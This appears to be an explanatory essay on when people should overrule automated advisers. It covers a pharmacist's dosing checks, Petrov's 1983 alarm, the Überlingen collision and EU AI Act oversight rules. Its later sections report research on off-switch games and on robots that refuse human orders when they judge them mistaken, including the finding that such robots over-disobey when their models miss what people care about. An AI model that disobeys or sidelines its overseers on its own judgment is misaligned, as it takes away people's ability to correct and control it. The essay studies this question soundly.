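Real checks make mistakes. The dose checker from earlier, for example, rejects 70% of wrong doses and 5% of right ones. In the seizure example, she should accept the doses it passes and overrule those it rejects. Over the 230 disagreements, she would accept 12 wrong doses and overrule about 10 right ones. Using the checker would reduce her average loss per patient by about 10.5 units, from 16.5 to about 6.

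In the overdose example, the same checker doesn't help. Even when it rejects the 20 mg dose, the chance that 20 mg is right falls only to about 25%, which is still above the 16.7% threshold. She would give 20 mg whatever the result, so she may as well skip the check. A check can help only if at least one possible result would change what she does.

### Waiting, reversing and compromising

A check may also take time. Suppose a perfect test is available, but the patient gets no drug until the result arrives, and each day of waiting does 5 units of harm. In the seizure example, waiting three days does 15 units of harm, slightly less than the test is worth. If the result takes four days, she should keep the 40 mg rather than wait. In the overdose example, the harm from even one day's delay outweighs the 3.5 units she could gain from the test.

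She can sometimes start with one dose and change it later instead of withholding the drug while she waits, so it matters which mistake she can undo. Suppose a blood test after two days would show that 20 mg was too little, and raising the dose then would cut the loss from 100 to 15. Suppose also that the loss from a wrong 40 mg stays at 20 because its side effects start at once. The threshold then falls from 0.833 to 15/35, or 0.43, and she should accept the 20 mg.

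This works only if the harm would take more than two days to occur and somebody does the test. A seizure on the first night might cause an injury that a later dose increase can't repair. A hospital that lets staff accept doubtful changes because they are reversible must also make sure someone checks the results in time.

Whether a compromise of 30 mg makes sense depends on how harm grows with the size of the error. In the seizure example:

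- If half the error does half the harm, the expected loss is 17.0, slightly worse than keeping 40 mg.
- If half the error does a quarter of the harm, the loss is only 8.5, about half that of either original dose.
- If any wrong dose does the full harm, the loss is 33.9, because 30 mg is wrong in every case.

Some outputs allow another kind of partial acceptance. If the system had changed ten items in a plan, the pharmacist could accept the nine she had checked and hold back the tenth, as long as the changes didn't depend on each other.

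### Petrov's five missiles

Stanislav Petrov had to decide with far more at stake. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow when its computers reported a missile launch from the United States. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that a siren howled and the system gave the alert its highest reliability rating. The system then reported four more launches, and its message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

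His instructions were to report strikes to the military and political leadership. No rule limited how long he could think, but every second he took left his superiors with less time. He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had happened, and he knew there had been no attack.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. A separate group of satellite radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, although protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 security levels, and he wasn't sure a real target could have passed them in the circumstances. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* gives the small number of missiles reported as another reason, and adds that the system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile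 launches.

Petrov could weigh this evidence without knowing how the software worked. The radar operators gave him a second source. A nuclear war would be unlikely to start with only five missiles, but a faulty detector could easily report five. As with Laplace's witness, it mattered how likely this particular report would be if the source were wrong.

Thirty years later, Petrov put the odds that the attack was real at 50–50 and said he had never been absolutely sure. If that estimate was right, he should have overruled the system if passing on a false alarm was worse than dismissing a real attack. Passing on a false alarm might have started a nuclear war that nobody intended. Dismissing a real attack would have given Soviet leaders less time to respond, but the missiles would already have been on their way. If the first mistake was ten times as bad as the second, he should have overruled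 the system as long as he thought the probability of a real attack was below 10/11, or about 91%.

But Petrov's report wouldn't have launched anything by itself. The scholar Pavel Podvig argues that at least three layers of assessment stood between Petrov's command centre and a launch. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear strategy, thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. If only one false report in ten would have led to war, the expected loss from a false report is a tenth of what it would be if every one did. In this example, that makes it equal to the loss from missing a real attack, so if the alarm is as likely to be real as false, neither choice is better. A Soviet general might also have considered missing a real attack a greater loss than this example assumes, because deterrence depends on being able to respond to one.

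### Two crews over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One was a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and the other a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Both had TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby traffic and tells pilots to climb or descend.

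Learmount, an aviation journalist, describes the sequence from the flight recorders and the air traffic control tapes. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly, and they complied within seven seconds. While they were descending, TCAS issued an instruction to climb. They kept descending, and seven seconds later the controller repeated his instruction to descend, which may have confirmed their decision. They also ignored a later warning to climb faster.

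*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU), includes a timeline of the last minute that records the words "It says 'climb'" and "He is guiding us down" in the Tupolev's cockpit.

TCAS told the 757's crew to descend, and they did so at once and informed the controller. The Tupolev's crew never told him about their own warning, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

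Either TCAS or the controller could have kept the aircraft apart. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If the 757 had stayed level, the controller's instruction would probably have taken the Tupolev safely below it. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS. The right move for the Tupolev's crew therefore depended on what the other crew did, as well as on which adviser was more reliable.

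That is a strong reason for a fixed rule. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, says TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. Aviation Safety Network lists the investigators' finding that, at the time of the collision, international and national regulations, manufacturers' instructions and airlines' procedures for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's crew therefore had seconds to choose between the conflicting instructions from TCAS and the controller, without a consistent rule.

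### Judging each case or following a rule

People know about Petrov and Überlingen, like the famous moves in chess and Go, because of how they ended, so the two cases are not proof that people should trust their judgment or that they should obey the machine. MIT Sloan Management Review calls Petrov "this sample size of one" and notes that nobody knows how often nuclear warning systems worked well and raised no false alarm.

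A rule helps pilots on a collision course because they need to know what the other crew will do and have almost no time. Petrov had a few minutes and a separate source of evidence, and he risked a mistake that, in his words, "nobody would be able to correct". Following the rule that told him to ignore the radar operators would have meant ignoring useful evidence. If the rule had instead required a second source before anyone reported an attack, he could have done the same thing without breaking it.

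Rules also keep people from making bad exceptions, as the bail judges and hiring managers described earlier often did. But a rule will go wrong in cases its writers didn't foresee. They can reduce these errors by including exceptions in advance, as Eurocontrol does for the risk of hitting the ground.

The pharmacist's hospital could adopt similar rules. Staff would accept the system's reductions for drugs that are dangerous in overdose, but for drugs that are dangerous when underdosed, they would keep the original dose until a blood test came back. A pharmacist could depart from either rule if she recorded a specific fact that the system lacked. She would still have to judge whether a fact qualified, but she wouldn't have to estimate losses during a shift.

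The hospital should be careful about judging such decisions by their results. In the seizure example, a pharmacist who always keeps 40 mg has a total loss of 3,800 units, compared with 4,000 if she accepted every change, even though she is wrong in 190 of 230 disagreements. A manager who counted only her mistakes would want her to stop. The 757's crew died because of what others did, and they were the only people involved in the collision to escape all criticism. By the odds Petrov later gave, he would have been wrong about half the time in situations like his.

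Results over many cases are still worth collecting, because they test the estimates behind the decisions. If the pharmacist were right in only 10 of the 230 disagreements, the system's chance of being right would be about 96%, and she should start accepting its changes.

### When the power to overrule is worth having

The pharmacist's system proposes a dose and waits for her decision, but a system that acts on its own could go ahead without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot designed to serve a person's interests would do better to let that person stop it.

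The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action has some value to the human, possibly negative, and switching off is worth zero. The human bases the choice on the action's value, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse on average than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The human's decision is in effect a perfect check, valuable for the same reason that a perfect check was worth 16.5 units to the pharmacist.

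A human who makes mistakes is a less useful check. Suppose a good action gains 10 units and a bad one loses 30, and the human is equally accurate at judging both. The table shows how accurate she must be before the robot should wait for her decision.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Accuracy the human needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 57% |
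| 95% | 8.0 | 9.5 | 86% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 97% |

The more reliable the robot's own estimate, the less a human can add and the more accurate she has to be for overruling it to help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so they think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

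Their own calculation uses a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is then:

advantage = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here *c* is the probability that the human reverses what the robot would otherwise have done, and *s* is the average rate at which she becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. The first term is the gain from her choices being related to the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random. If her choices are unrelated to the action's value, letting her decide can only make things worse.

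The same condition applies to the pharmacist's overrides, and how hard it is to meet depends on the losses. In the seizure example, letting her overrule changes is better than accepting them all if she is at least about as likely to overrule a wrong change as a right one. In the overdose example, she would have to be about 24 times as likely to overrule a wrong change as a right one. Few people in the field studies seem to have told wrong changes from right ones nearly that well.

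Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot doubt itself more, as a designer might do for safety, would make it defer more but reduce its average value to the customer. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The model covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only new evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that the bell curve and the assumed pattern of human error are usually unrealistic, and gives a more general solution in which the robot's choice depends on five statistics. Both versions assume that the robot's goal is to serve the human, so they are of little use for a system that vendors have trained to look helpful.

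### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that take orders from a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot carries out every order. The other uses her orders as evidence to estimate her preferences, then does whatever best fits that estimate, even if that means refusing an order.

If a person makes mistakes, a robot that acts on a correct model of what she wants can always do better than one that simply obeys, because the obedient robot can never do better than her orders. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot that used a model gained more and obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. It eventually gained most from the people who gave the worst orders, but it learned more slowly from them because a bad order is poor evidence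 of what someone wants.

This apparent argument for letting the dosing system overrule the pharmacist depends on what the system's model includes. When the robot's model left out things the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to its model made it more obedient and did no lasting harm.

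The patient with the lung clot, for example, was afraid of bleeding. A system that accounted only for the medical risks of clots and bleeds would classify a physician's milder treatment as a mistake, and could overrule it with high confidence.

Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect such gaps in a robot's model. With one method of estimating preferences, a robot whose model is right should almost always agree with the person's first order. They therefore had the robot obey the first ten orders and record how often it would have obeyed based on an estimate from a single order. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when none were.

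They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable. They assume that the human knows her own goals, which is more plausible for a patient's priorities than for how quickly a failing kidney clears a drug. Their argument is therefore a stronger reason to give people the last word on what a treatment is for than on its pharmacology.

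### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely.

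These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". A pharmacist covered by Article 14 must be able to overrule the system, but the article doesn't require her to do so in any particular case. The rules are stricter for identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

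The European Commission had expected most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the same date. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, the rules start on 2 August 2028. This later date would probably apply to a dosing system that counts as a medical device.

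Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private hospital could therefore keep an unchanged older system without meeting Article 14, though other medical and data protection laws would still apply.

A formal power to overrule may matter little if nobody uses it. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for France's data protection authority, describes a 2023 ruling on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Bank employees formally made the lending decisions, but they systematically relied on the company's score. The EU's Court of Justice therefore treated the score itself as a fully automated decision.

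Rubber-stamping is hard to recognise from acceptance rates alone. In the overdose example, a pharmacist who thought carefully about every change would still accept nearly all of them. The hospital would learn more by planting wrong doses and checking whether the pharmacist catches them.

Liability for a wrong dose depends on the country and the facts, but fear of blame can distort decisions anywhere. Barot notes that when responsibility falls on the algorithm, a person who departs from its advice takes on responsibility she could have avoided. Petrov also had this incentive to defer. He told the BBC that if he had passed the alert on, "nobody would have said a word against it".

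In the seizure example, suppose that wrongly overruling the system harms the patient by 20 units and the pharmacist, through blame, by another 30, while wrongly accepting its change does her no personal harm. If she counts the blame, her threshold for accepting the change falls from 0.833 to 100/150, or 0.667. She would then accept the 20 mg, although keeping 40 mg is slightly better for the patient. If the hospital blamed her only for wrongly accepting changes, she would have a reason to overrule too often. The hospital could reduce both distortions by judging her on what she knew and recorded when she decided.
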